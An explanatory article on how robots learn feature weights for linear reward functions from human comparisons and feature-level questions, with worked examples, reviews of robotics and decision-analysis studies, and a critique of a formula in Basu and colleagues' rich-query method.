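# Asking people about individual features of robot behaviour: methods that rely on hand-designed features

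## What does it mean to weight a feature of robot behaviour?

A robot that plans its own movements needs a way to score them. Engineers usually give it a reward function, a formula that turns a stretch of behaviour into a single number, and the robot looks for the behaviour with the highest number. In many methods, this formula combines features with weights. A feature is a number that measures one aspect of the behaviour, such as average speed or distance to a person. Its weight sets how much that aspect counts and whether it raises or lowers the score. An engineer writes the features in advance, and the robot learns the weights from a person, usually by showing two behaviours and asking which is better overall. Some methods also ask about the features themselves, for instance which one determined the person's choice.

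The weights come from people because engineers are bad at guessing them. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) recall a simulated car whose reward encouraged high speed on a highway, and which learned to spin rapidly in circles. Knowing how to do a task does not help much either. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

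### A worked example

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a slower one on a motorway. It can pass (A) or hold back (B). Each option is a trajectory, which is one complete run of behaviour made up of states (position, heading, speed) and actions (steering, braking).

The engineer has written three features, each running from 0 to 1. Speed is the car's speed as a share of the limit. Lane-keeping is 1 at the centre of a lane and 0 on the line. Clearance is 0 at contact with another car and 1 at fifty metres or more. Each is an average over the trajectory, so if A reaches 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the limit at three sampled moments, its speed feature is 0.9. Take a passenger who cares most about clearance:

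| Feature | Weight | A (passes) | B (holds back) | Adds to A's reward | Adds to B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Lane-keeping | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Clearance | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Total | | | | 0.75 | 1.07 |

B wins by 0.32. In symbols, the reward of a trajectory is R = θ·Φ, where Φ is the list of feature values, θ is the list of weights, and the dot means "multiply each pair and add up". This is the linear reward. (Many papers sum each feature over the trajectory instead of averaging it, which makes no difference to the ranking when the trajectories are equally long.)

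Linearity is restrictive because it fixes the rate at which features trade off. With these weights, an extra 0.2 of speed makes up for a loss of 0.1 of clearance, whether the next car is forty metres away or four. An engineer who wants the last few metres to count for more has to build that into the feature. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) did this for a driving simulator in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, using an exponential collision feature that changes steeply close to the other car and hardly at all far from it.

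### A weight is a price per unit

If the engineer measured speed in kilometres per hour, with a limit of 120, the same passenger's speed weight would be 0.4 divided by 120, or about 0.0033. The car would behave identically, but anyone who compared 0.0033 with the clearance weight of 0.8 would conclude that the passenger barely cares about speed. Two weights are comparable only when their features share a scale. Abbeel and Ng therefore keep every feature between 0 and 1 and cap the total size of the weights at 1, and Katz and colleagues normalise their features so that none exceeds 1 in magnitude.

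Even when features share a common scale, a large weight may contribute little to the score. In Abbeel and Ng's experiment, one of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and an algorithm searched for weights that would reproduce each style. For the "nice" style, whose first priority was to avoid collisions, the collision weight was −0.077 and the right-lane weight was +0.032. The resulting driver almost never crashed, so the collision term added almost nothing to its score. It spent 60 per cent of its time in the right lane, which added about 0.019. The large collision weight affected the driving by ruling out other trajectories.

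A feature's name can also be misleading. The "keeping speed" feature in Katz and colleagues' simulator is −(v − 1)², where v is the car's speed, so it is highest at a target speed of 1 and decreases as the car goes slower or faster than that. A large weight on it means that the person wants the car to hold the target speed, rather than to go fast.

### From answers to weights

Hardly anyone could state their weights if asked, but most people can watch A and B and pick one. A question of this kind is a comparison query. To learn from the answer, the robot needs a model of how the answer depends on the weights, and the standard one, the Bradley-Terry model, allows for mistakes:

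P(person chooses B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(B) − R(A))))

The more B's reward exceeds A's, the more likely the person is to choose B. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person's answers follow their true reward. In the motorway example, where B's reward is 0.32 higher, the passenger picks B with probability 0.50 if β is 0 (pure guessing), 0.58 if β is 1, 0.83 if β is 5 and 0.96 if β is 10.

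Comparisons can't determine the scale of the weights separately from β, because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward gap. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged. Researchers usually fix the scale by convention. Palan and colleagues restrict θ to a length of at most 1, as do Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, whose comparison model also omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) has the same problem when simulating people across tasks whose rewards differ greatly in size, and rescales each reward until the simulated person chooses the better option with an average probability of 0.9.

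The robot does not jump from one answer to one set of weights. It keeps a belief, a probability for every candidate θ, and revises it by Bayes' rule: multiply each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given the observed answer, then rescale so that everything sums to 1. Real systems do this with samples from a continuous range of weights. Three candidates are enough to see what happens. Say the robot starts with no favourite, assumes β = 5, and hears that the passenger prefers B:

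| Candidate | Speed, lane-keeping, clearance | Chance of answering B | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.87 | 33% | 41% |
| Tidy | 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.87 | 33% | 41% |
| Hurried | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.37 | 33% | 17% |

The hurried candidate is now less likely. The choice of B doesn't help the robot tell the cautious candidate from the tidy one, because B was both roomier and better centred, so either preference explains the choice equally well.

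The central weakness of overall comparisons is that one answer reveals little about any single weight. Even if the person never errs, the answer B establishes only that 0.4 times the lane-keeping weight plus 0.4 times the clearance weight exceeds 0.3 times the speed weight. A passenger with weights of 0.1 for speed, −0.3 for lane-keeping and 0.9 for clearance would also choose B, despite disliking the centre of the lane, so the answer doesn't determine even the sign of the lane-keeping weight. Geometrically, each comparison cuts the space of possible weights with a flat plane and keeps one side.

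Bıyık and colleagues state that each comparison gives at most one bit of information. In their driving simulation, the robot needed 30 comparisons to get as close to the true weights as it got with one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons. The demonstration was a trajectory steered by the simulated user. Palan and colleagues also describe comparisons as slow to find the rough region where the true weights lie, but quick and accurate once there.

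A robot can behave well without learning the exact weights, but wrong weights can cause it to fail when its surroundings change. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, without necessarily recovering that reward. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) also points out that the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently the two rewards function. Bıyık and colleagues had people teach a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, and some of the rewards learned from demonstrations alone put too much weight on avoidance. In a test where the obstacle stood closer to the robot than in training, the arm did not try to reach the goal, because the penalty for going near the obstacle outweighed the reward for arriving.

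### Choosing the next question

Because each answer provides so little information, the robot needs to choose its questions well. In active query selection, it scores many possible questions by how informative their answers are likely to be, then asks the best one. Finding the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable (NP-hard), so practical systems pick one question at a time.

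The older scoring rule is volume removal. An answer removes probability from every candidate that made it unlikely. Because the robot doesn't know which answer it will get, it chooses the question that removes the most probability in the worst case. In the Stanford AI Lab's account of the method, the robot maximises the smaller of E[1 − P(A)] and E[1 − P(B)], where E averages over the current belief. In practice this favours questions whose answer the robot cannot predict.

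Information gain is the main alternative. It is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have when giving it, both measured in bits. Here is how the two rules score three possible follow-ups to the motorway question, starting from the revised belief above. C and D are new trajectories at equal speed, and C scores 0.5 higher than D on lane-keeping and 0.5 lower on clearance.

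| Next question | Chance of the first option | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B again | 22% | 0.22 | 0.13 bits |
| C or D | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 bits |
| A or an exact copy of A | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |

C against D is clearly the question to ask, since the cautious and the tidy passenger would answer it differently. Volume removal does not distinguish it from the absurd question in the last row. The robot is unsure of the answer in both cases, but in the last row only because the passenger would be choosing at random. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options is always among the best possible by volume removal and always the worst by information gain.

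Exact copies are rare in real systems, but near-copies do occur. Bıyık and colleagues asked participants 30 questions in each task, half chosen by each rule. Fifteen people took part in two simulated tasks and 12 in a task with a physical robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In both simulated tasks, they less often reported being unable to tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. The groups were small, but the simulations gave similar results, and the proof provides a reason for them.

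For linear rewards, *Improving through Interaction* (2026) shows that the information gain rule favours pairs of trajectories whose feature difference is at right angles to the current best estimate of the weights, so that the estimate predicts a tie, and whose features are otherwise as far apart as possible. Such pairs can be bizarre. Katz and colleagues show one from the driving simulator, in which the person must choose between a car that repeatedly crashes into its neighbour and a car that leaves the road and reverses. They preferred to show only trajectories that are optimal for some plausible set of weights, and gave up some information to get realistic driving.

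### Where the method came from

The history starts with demonstrations. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell studied how to infer the reward behind observed behaviour, and for large problems they approximated that reward as a linear function. They found that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, four years later, also relied on a linear reward.

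Demonstrations have their own problems, though. Robot arms are awkward to steer by hand, and people want a self-driving car to drive more defensively than they do. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, replaced demonstrations with comparisons and had the system construct its own pairs of trajectories by volume removal. In a driving simulation, their method learned the desired reward faster than versions that did not select questions actively or did not construct them. They also tested it with real people, who, according to Katz and colleagues, ended up with similar reward functions. Perhaps people do largely agree about driving, or perhaps the features were too coarse to capture their differences. Katz and colleagues pursue the second possibility.

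Later work has kept most of this method. *CRED* (2026) lets the robot choose both the two trajectories and the surroundings in which they play out, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies information gain to the parameters of a learned reward model. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still learns weights from Bradley-Terry answers, but sets β separately for each query according to which features the person is likely to attend to. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) had already addressed the weakness of the comparison itself by then asking the person which feature was most responsible for their choice.

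## What can a robot ask a person about a single feature?

Besides asking which feature mattered most, a robot can ask whether a feature matters at all, which of two options is better on it, or how much weight it should get. For the motorway passenger of the worked example, the four questions might sound like this:

| Question | Example | What the robot learns from a reliable answer |
|---|---|---|
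| Relevance | "Does it matter to you whether the car stays in the centre of its lane?" | Whether the lane-keeping weight is zero |
| Greatest influence | "What counted most when you chose to hold back?" | Which feature did most to separate A from B |
| Per-feature preference | "Looking only at speed, which of the two was better?" | Whether the speed weight is positive or negative |
| Weight | "How important is speed to you, from 0 to 10?" | The size of the speed weight |

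Per-feature preferences show whether the passenger wants more or less of a feature, which the robot can't learn by calculating the speed and clearance of both trajectories itself. They can also suggest that the calculation is wrong. If the passenger says that A was better on clearance, although A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.7, then either they enjoy driving close to other cars or the engineer's formula does not measure what they mean by clearance. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng et al., 2024) uses per-feature answers.

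### Asking whether a feature matters

The relevance question came to robotics from text classification. Someone training an email filter can label messages one by one, but it is much faster to tell the filter that a certain word is a strong sign of a certain category. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, developed an equivalent for a robot that learns to pour water from a teacher moving its arm through the motion a few times.

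The robot fits a bell-shaped distribution to the hand positions where the demonstrations began, and treats likely positions as acceptable places to start. It then asks, "Does height matter at the start of pouring?" If the teacher says no, the robot stretches the distribution along the height axis and can propose much higher or lower starting points. For the end of the pour, the answer is presumably yes, so the robot tests only heights close to the demonstrated ones. The answers are useful but don't provide a feature weight, because a teacher who says that height matters has not said whether higher is better, or how much speed they would give up for a better height.

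In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) compared feature queries, such as "Can I pour salt from any height?", with two alternatives. In a label query, the robot performs the action and asks whether it was right, as in "Can I pour salt like this?" In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation and asks the teacher to show what to do, as in "Can you show me how to pour salt from here?" All three examples come from a Georgia Tech press release (2012).

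Cakmak and Thomaz first looked at what people ask when they are learning, because they suspected that such questions would also be easy to answer. Twelve participants each learned four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles according to the unstated rules of a "sandwich". For each task they watched two recorded demonstrations, asked an experimenter at least three questions, and then did the task themselves. On average they asked 41 questions in about 25 minutes. Cakmak and Thomaz classed 82 per cent of the questions as feature queries, 14 per cent as label queries and 4 per cent as demonstration queries.

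In 35 per cent of the feature queries, the participant asked whether a feature had to have a certain value, as in "The circle on the top, it has to be green?" In 28 per cent they asked whether a feature mattered at all, in 27 per cent whether a certain value was allowed, and in 10 per cent what the allowed values were. Questions about whether a feature mattered made up a little under a quarter of all the questions people asked. The tasks had right answers, so nobody needed to ask about weights.

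The study's design also contributed to the 82 per cent figure. The feature category was very broad, covering any general question about some aspect of the task. Participants could also replay the videos whenever they liked, so they had less reason to request another demonstration.

In 59 per cent of feature queries, people did more than speak: they pointed at an object, held it up or acted out a value, for instance by showing several grips while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can do the same to ask about features that an inexperienced teacher may struggle to understand from a verbal description, such as the orientation of the hand around a particular axis.

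### Teaching Simon

Eighteen other people then taught three skills to Simon, a humanoid robot with an upper body only. They guided its arm through two demonstrations of each skill and answered two scripted questions about it. Simon always asked label queries about pouring cereal, demonstration queries about adding salt, and feature queries about pouring a soft drink. At the end, participants ranked the types of query:

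| Type of query | Ranked smartest | Ranked most informative | Ranked easiest to answer | Average time to ask | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 people | 4 people | 10 people | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Demonstration | 2 people | 8 people | 3 people | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |
| Feature | 13 people | 6 people | 5 people | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |

Only the ranking by smartness was statistically significant. Thirteen of the 18 participants ranked feature queries as the smartest, and one of them explained that these questions showed an understanding of the task's constraints rather than just of trajectories. Label queries ranked highest for ease, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. Feature queries took longer to answer partly because a few participants, none of them native English speakers, needed to hear the question again. Without those cases, feature queries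 took an average of 4.1 seconds to answer.

The study did not include a learning algorithm, so it could not measure whether queries that seemed smart were also useful. The pairing of queries and skills was also fixed, so a participant might have ranked feature queries higher just because they liked the soft-drink task. Georgia Tech's press release went beyond the evidence when it presented feature queries as the most likely to make for a smooth and productive relationship with a robot.

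In their guidelines, Cakmak and Thomaz recommend feature queries as the main type, but note that these are the hardest to generate automatically in a form that people understand. When the robot falls back on label queries, it should preferably pause after each part of the action and ask whether it is right so far, since a "no" at the end doesn't reveal which part went wrong. Cakmak and Thomaz favour yes-or-no questions, but want the robot to handle "sometimes" too. One participant answered yes to a question about cereal, then added in the questionnaire that this would only work with a full box.

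### Can people pick out the relevant features?

Simon asked about one feature at a time. In *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz (2018) gave people the whole list of features and measured whether their choices helped. The robot had 84 features it could use to sort groceries into produce, snacks, tins and jars, and drinks. Some described the object's colour, size and weight, while others recorded the angles of the robot's arm joints or the noise in the room.

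Thirty participants worked in three groups of ten. One group ticked the useful features, and another struck out the useless ones. The third chose three example objects per category, from which an algorithm inferred the features, and then also ticked or struck out features. This gave five methods in total. The researchers trained classifiers on the resulting features and tested them on 1,000 images, alongside classifiers that used all 84 features or a subset picked by an algorithm.

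With only 12 training images, ticking features gave the best results. It was significantly more accurate than using every feature, letting the algorithm choose, striking features out, or giving examples alone, but not significantly more accurate than the two combined methods (p = 0.09 and p = 0.07). The algorithm, which had to find patterns in those 12 images, did no better than using every feature. With 100 images, ticking no longer had an advantage over the algorithm. Bullard and colleagues had predicted that people would be better at giving examples than at naming features, but with little data they found the reverse. The p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the analysis treats ten training runs for each of ten people as 100 separate observations.

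A follow-up survey found a limit to this ability. Forty-eight participants selected features for playing Pac-Man, for steering a robot through a crowd, and for telling fire from smoke and reflections in thermal images. Their majority choices agreed well with published feature sets for the first two tasks but not for the third, where the useful features included the skewness and entropy of pixel intensities.

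So when examples are scarce, it is worth asking people which features matter, as long as they can understand the features. In her doctoral thesis, *Managing learning interactions for collaborative robot learning*, Bullard (2019) later studied how a robot can decide for itself when to ask for an example and when to ask about features. But the researchers could check people's choices against the correct sorting of the groceries, and there is no correct answer to check against when the question is how a passenger wants to be driven.

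### Why "how important is speed?" has no definite answer

The robot can learn from answers about relevance which weights are not zero, but not how large they are. It could ask people for the sizes directly. Decision analysts have long studied the results of asking people for weights, because they help people choose between jobs, cars or power plants by scoring each option on several attributes and adding up the weighted scores. This additive model has the same form as the linear reward.

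The main difficulty is that a feature's importance depends on how much it can vary. Take the motorway passenger again, with a weight of 0.4 on speed and 0.8 on clearance. On an open road, the car might travel at 60 to 120 kilometres per hour, which is half of the speed scale, so speed can change the reward by 0.2. In dense traffic, the range might be 100 to 106, so speed can change the reward by only 0.02. If clearance can vary from 10 to 40 metres in both cases, it can change the reward by 0.48 in each. Speed is therefore about two-fifths as important as clearance on the open road and almost irrelevant in traffic, although the passenger's wishes are the same.

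Analysts often rescale each attribute so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The weights then have to shrink or grow with the range. People don't adjust them nearly enough, as von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. Their index of range sensitivity is 1 when people adjust their weights fully and 0 when they don't adjust them at all. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects the results of several such studies. The most telling are from Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), which compared three ways of asking:

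| Method | What the person does | Range sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Says how important each attribute is | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | Imagines an option that is worst on everything, then compares the value of raising each attribute to its best level | 0.62 |
| Trade-off | Says how much of one attribute they would give up for a stated gain in another | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation is that people take the range into account when the method makes them compare actual amounts. This also supports comparison queries, since a passenger who watches A and B judges particular speeds against particular distances. Trade-off questions have their own bias, though. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) found, with 336 participants, that the weights depended on which attribute served as the reference for the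 trades. Using both the most and the least important attributes as references reduced the bias.

Monat gives an example of how a direct rating can lead to a bad choice. A car buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost between $15,900 and $16,100. After rescaling, the cheapest car scores 7.0 and the most expensive scores 3.0, so the buyer chooses the cheapest car to save $200, even though it is worst, or joint worst, on everything else.

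Most analysts would respond by changing the question, for example to swing weighting, but Monat would rather change the scale. He thinks people have a fairly stable idea of what a good or a terrible price is, so the analyst should let them set the ends of the scale from experience and then use their importance ratings as given. When 42 people tried both methods on a similar set of cars, swing weighting gave 14 per cent of them a higher score for a car that was $100 cheaper than another but no better in any other respect. Monat's method did this for none of them. Monat deliberately picked cases in which rescaling was likely to cause trouble, so the experiment doesn't show that his method is better in general.

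With either approach, the robot has to tell the person what the ends of the scale are. If a slider is labelled "speed" but shows no values, the passenger has to imagine the range, which may differ from the one the engineer used.

### Splitting a feature changes its weight

Direct weights also depend on how finely the engineer has divided the list. Suppose the engineer splits clearance into three features: distance to the car ahead, to the cars alongside and to the car behind. A passenger who cares as much about clearance as before should give these three features the same total weight that clearance had. But people tend to give different attributes similar weights, as Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021) discuss in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*. A passenger who divides 100 points equally gives clearance about 33 points when it is one of three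 features, but a total of 60 when it makes up three of five.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, studied how weights change when objectives are split in this way. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, acknowledged that experiments suggested a higher weight for split attributes, but objected that these results were averages over large groups. They argued that averages drift towards equal weights and do not describe what any individual does. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports a later experiment that supports their caution, in which splitting an attribute could raise or lower its weight. The proposed reason is that the numbers people give mostly express a ranking, and only partly the strength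 of their preferences.

People with a stake in the subject also show the effect. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) reports it among employees of an electric utility who weighted the environmental and economic effects of expanding the power system. Their answers fitted a model in which people start from a convenient value and adjust too little. An analyst can use this model to estimate the size of the bias and correct the weights afterwards.

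### Robots whose users set the weights

Evidence from robotics is limited. Few studies let people set feature weights directly, and those that do rarely ask people what they themselves want.

The largest study is *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018). It had 30 people use sliders to set feature weights for a simple grid navigation task, and 60 people do the same for a simulated robot arm in a household. The arm's four features were its distances to a person's head, their torso, a vase and the table. Users could run a simulation to see the movement their weights produced. Sometimes they had to find one set of weights that worked in every environment, and sometimes they set weights for each environment separately, after which an algorithm inferred a common reward. Working on one environment at a time took 51 per cent less time on average,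 and in new environments the resulting behaviour lost 70 per cent less reward relative to the best possible.

Ratner and colleagues asked participants to reproduce a target trajectory they had been shown, rather than to express their own preferences. This allowed error to be measured exactly. The study shows that people can tune weights by trial and error when they can see the consequences, but it provides little evidence about whether they could name the right weights for their own preferences.

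Even experts find the tuning laborious. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, so that the reward would agree with another expert's choices between pairs of videos. Five of them saw the total reward that their weights gave to each video. They averaged 50 adjustments, and landers trained on their final rewards touched down on the pad in 20 per cent of attempts. The other six also saw a running score of how well their reward agreed with the expert's choices. They averaged 44 adjustments, and their landers succeeded 63 per cent of the time. With groups this small, the size of the gap is very uncertain, but 20 per cent is a poor result for professionals. Reading a finished reward function is also hard. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*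 (2025), participants chose between reward functions, and 55 per cent of those who saw only the functions did no better than chance.

People may still like having the controls. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, let operators of simulated unmanned vehicles decide what the automatic planner should optimise. Operators rated their confidence and performance highest when they could combine several goals, all weighted equally, but their actual mission performance did not differ significantly. Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Forest and others, in which six people could adjust five weights while planning drone missions. They trusted the planner more when they controlled the weights, but an interface without that control produced the best plans, judged by time and target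 value. The participants later said they had also been weighing risk and other factors. They may have set the weights badly, or set them well for goals that the experimenters weren't scoring.

Some researchers have avoided asking users for weights. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) give users a slider to show how much they prefer one whole trajectory to another. In an earlier study, *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019) had users draw traffic rules for a transport robot on a map of an industrial site, including one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. Each rule's weight represented how much time a route had to save for breaking the rule to be acceptable. So that users did not have to state these weights, the system inferred them from at most 20 choices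 between routes. Nearly all users accepted some routes that broke their own rules, and the robot's performance improved by 14 per cent on average. Treating the drawn rules as final would have overstated how much many of them mattered to the people who drew them.

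## How does asking "which feature mattered most?" teach the robot?

In Basu and colleagues' experiments, the person watches two simulated drives and picks the better one. The person then chooses, from the robot's list of features, the one "most responsible for the difference in your preference". The researchers call the two questions together a rich query.

### Which feature will the person name?

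The Bradley-Terry model covers the choice between A and B. The model for the second answer starts from each feature's contribution to the gap in reward. For the motorway passenger, A and B differ by 0.4 on clearance, which has a weight of 0.8, so clearance contributes 0.32. Speed contributes 0.12 (0.3 × 0.4), and so does lane-keeping (0.4 × 0.3). The model assumes that people tend to name the feature with the largest contribution, but sometimes slip:

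P(person names feature i) = exp(β θᵢ |ΔΦᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(β θⱼ |ΔΦⱼ|)

Here θᵢ is the weight of feature i, ΔΦᵢ is the difference between the two trajectories on that feature, and the sum runs over all the features. This β describes how reliable the feature answers are and can differ from the β for comparisons. If this β is 5, the passenger names clearance 58 per cent of the time, and speed and lane-keeping 21 per cent each.

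The answer depends on the two trajectories as well as on the weights. If both cars had kept the same distance from their neighbours, clearance would have contributed nothing to the choice, however much the passenger cared about it. The passenger has also just seen how much distance each car kept, so they don't have to imagine a range of distances, as they would if asked "how important is clearance to you?"

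The formula implausibly gives a feature some chance of being the answer even when the trajectories are identical on it, because exp(0) is 1. Suppose six of seven features are identical in both trajectories, and the seventh contributes 0.32. With β at 5, the formula predicts that the person will name the seventh feature only 45 per cent of the time. Real people would surely do better, so with a long list the robot may learn less from a clear answer than it should.

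### Combining the two answers

Basu and colleagues treat the two answers as independent given the weights. The probability of hearing "A, because of feature 1" is therefore the probability of "A" multiplied by the probability of "feature 1", and the robot uses this product to update its belief.

A small example shows how much the second answer can add. The robot considers two candidate sets of weights on two features equally likely. A scores 1 higher than B on feature 1 and 0.5 higher on feature 2. β is 2 for both questions.

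| Candidate | Weights | Chance of "A" | Chance of "feature 1" | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The answer "A" raises the belief in the first candidate only from 0.50 to 0.53, because both candidates prefer A. Adding the answer "feature 1" raises it to 0.69. If the person had said "feature 2" instead, it would have fallen to 0.27. Before the person answers either question, the expected information gain is about 0.01 bits from the comparison and 0.13 bits from the feature question.

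The follow-up also helps the robot distinguish the cautious motorway passenger from the tidy one, who were equally likely after the choice of B. With β at 5 for both questions, the answer "clearance" raises the robot's belief that the passenger is cautious from 41 to 72 per cent and lowers its belief that the passenger is tidy from 41 to 18 per cent.

More recent methods use reasons in a similar way. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people explain their choice in ordinary language, for instance by saying that the robot picked up the large box. The explanation helps the robot avoid rewarding an irrelevant feature that happened to accompany the choice. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a reward model on preferences and labels for the reasons behind them.

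Speed counted against the motorway passenger's choice to hold back, since passing was faster, while lane-keeping counted in favour of it. Because of the independence assumption, the model still gives the passenger the same 21 per cent chance of naming each feature. This is odd, because somebody who has just picked B will probably hear the follow-up as "why B?" and name an advantage of B.

Basu and colleagues mention an alternative that allows for this, in which a feature is a likely answer only if it favours the chosen trajectory. They call independence a design choice. One advantage of independence is that a person who picks the wrong trajectory can still give useful information about which feature matters. Under the alternative, that mistake would also distort what the robot learns from the person's answer about features.

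### What happens when a weight is negative?

In the printed formula, the absolute value covers the difference between the trajectories but not the weight. This doesn't matter while every weight is positive. If a weight is negative, the exponent becomes negative too, and the formula predicts that the more strongly a person dislikes a feature, the less likely they are to name it.

Suppose feature 1 in the small example is closeness to other cars. One candidate passenger likes being close, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other dislikes it, with weights of −0.8 and 0.2. The trajectories and β are as before, so A is the drive that goes closer to them. The real passenger dislikes closeness, chooses B, and correctly names closeness as the reason.

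| Candidate | Chance of "B" | Chance of "closeness", as printed | Chance of "closeness", with the absolute value around weight and difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes closeness | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dislikes closeness | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The choice of B raises the robot's belief that the passenger dislikes closeness from 0.50 to 0.85. With the printed formula, the second answer then returns it to exactly 0.50, so the robot has learned nothing from two correct answers. If the absolute value covers the weight as well, the belief stays at 0.85. This makes sense because the feature answer shows that closeness matters, and the comparison shows in which direction.

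The printed version is probably a mistake. When Basu and colleagues fit β to people's answers, their formula puts the absolute value around both the weight and the difference, and their verbal description also fits that version better. But the printed version also appears in Basu's 2019 dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, so a reader who implements either text as written will get the faulty formula.

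Simulations might not reveal the fault, because the simulated users answer using the same formula the robot uses to interpret them. The fault would show up with real people, and negative weights do occur in driving. In a later study with ten users, Basu found that closeness to other cars received a large negative weight. An engineer can avoid this by measuring distance instead of closeness, so the expected weight is positive. That doesn't help with a feature such as keeping to the right-hand lane, which some people may want and others may not.

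### Choosing a rich query

Basu and colleagues choose questions by applying the volume removal rule of Sadigh and colleagues to the combined answers, but they maximise the average volume removed instead of the worst case. A query's score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities that the robot gives to each combined answer.

In the small example with two positive candidates, the four combined answers have probabilities of about 0.50, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.08, so the query scores 0.63. A useless query with two identical trajectories would make all four answers equally likely and score 0.75, so the known flaw of volume removal also affects rich queries. With seven features there are 14 combined answers, and the useless query gets the highest possible score, 0.93.

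The researchers limited this problem by having the robot choose from a fixed pool of about 7,000 queries. They built the pool from 40 traffic situations and 19 plausible reward functions, after rejecting reward functions that, for example, encouraged crashes. Each trajectory was the best one according to some reward function, so the person was in effect comparing driving styles. Two styles can still produce very similar driving in the same situation, so the pool may have contained some near-identical pairs.

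*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) suggests another safeguard for comparisons. It subtracts a penalty from each question's expected information gain, and the robot stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. One version of the penalty favours pairs that differ mainly on a single feature, because these may be easier to interpret. In a rich query, however, if only one feature differs, the person can easily say which feature was responsible, but the robot learns nothing from that answer.

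### Results with simulated users

Basu and colleagues gave simulated users 20 different sets of true weights on seven driving features, and compared rich queries with plain comparisons over as many as 40 queries. They used four measures:

- the probability that the robot assigned to the true weights
- the total probability of all weights close to the true ones (a dot product above 0.9)
- the match between the true weights and the robot's single best guess
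- the regret, meaning how much true reward the car lost in test situations by driving according to the robot's best guess

Rich queries were better on all four measures, both when users answered perfectly and when they made mistakes. With perfect users, the effect was very strong for the probability of the true weights (F = 374) and much weaker for the best guess (F = 4.9, p = 0.02). The feature answers mostly made the robot more certain and changed its best guess less. The effect on regret, the measure closest to what a passenger would notice, was between the two (F = 10.1).

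For users who made mistakes, the researchers ran every combination of method and true weights 100 times, and all four differences were significant at p < 0.0001. With so many runs, even a tiny difference would reach that level, so the significance is less useful than the finding that the advantage appeared on every measure when the answers were noisy.

### How reliable are the answers?

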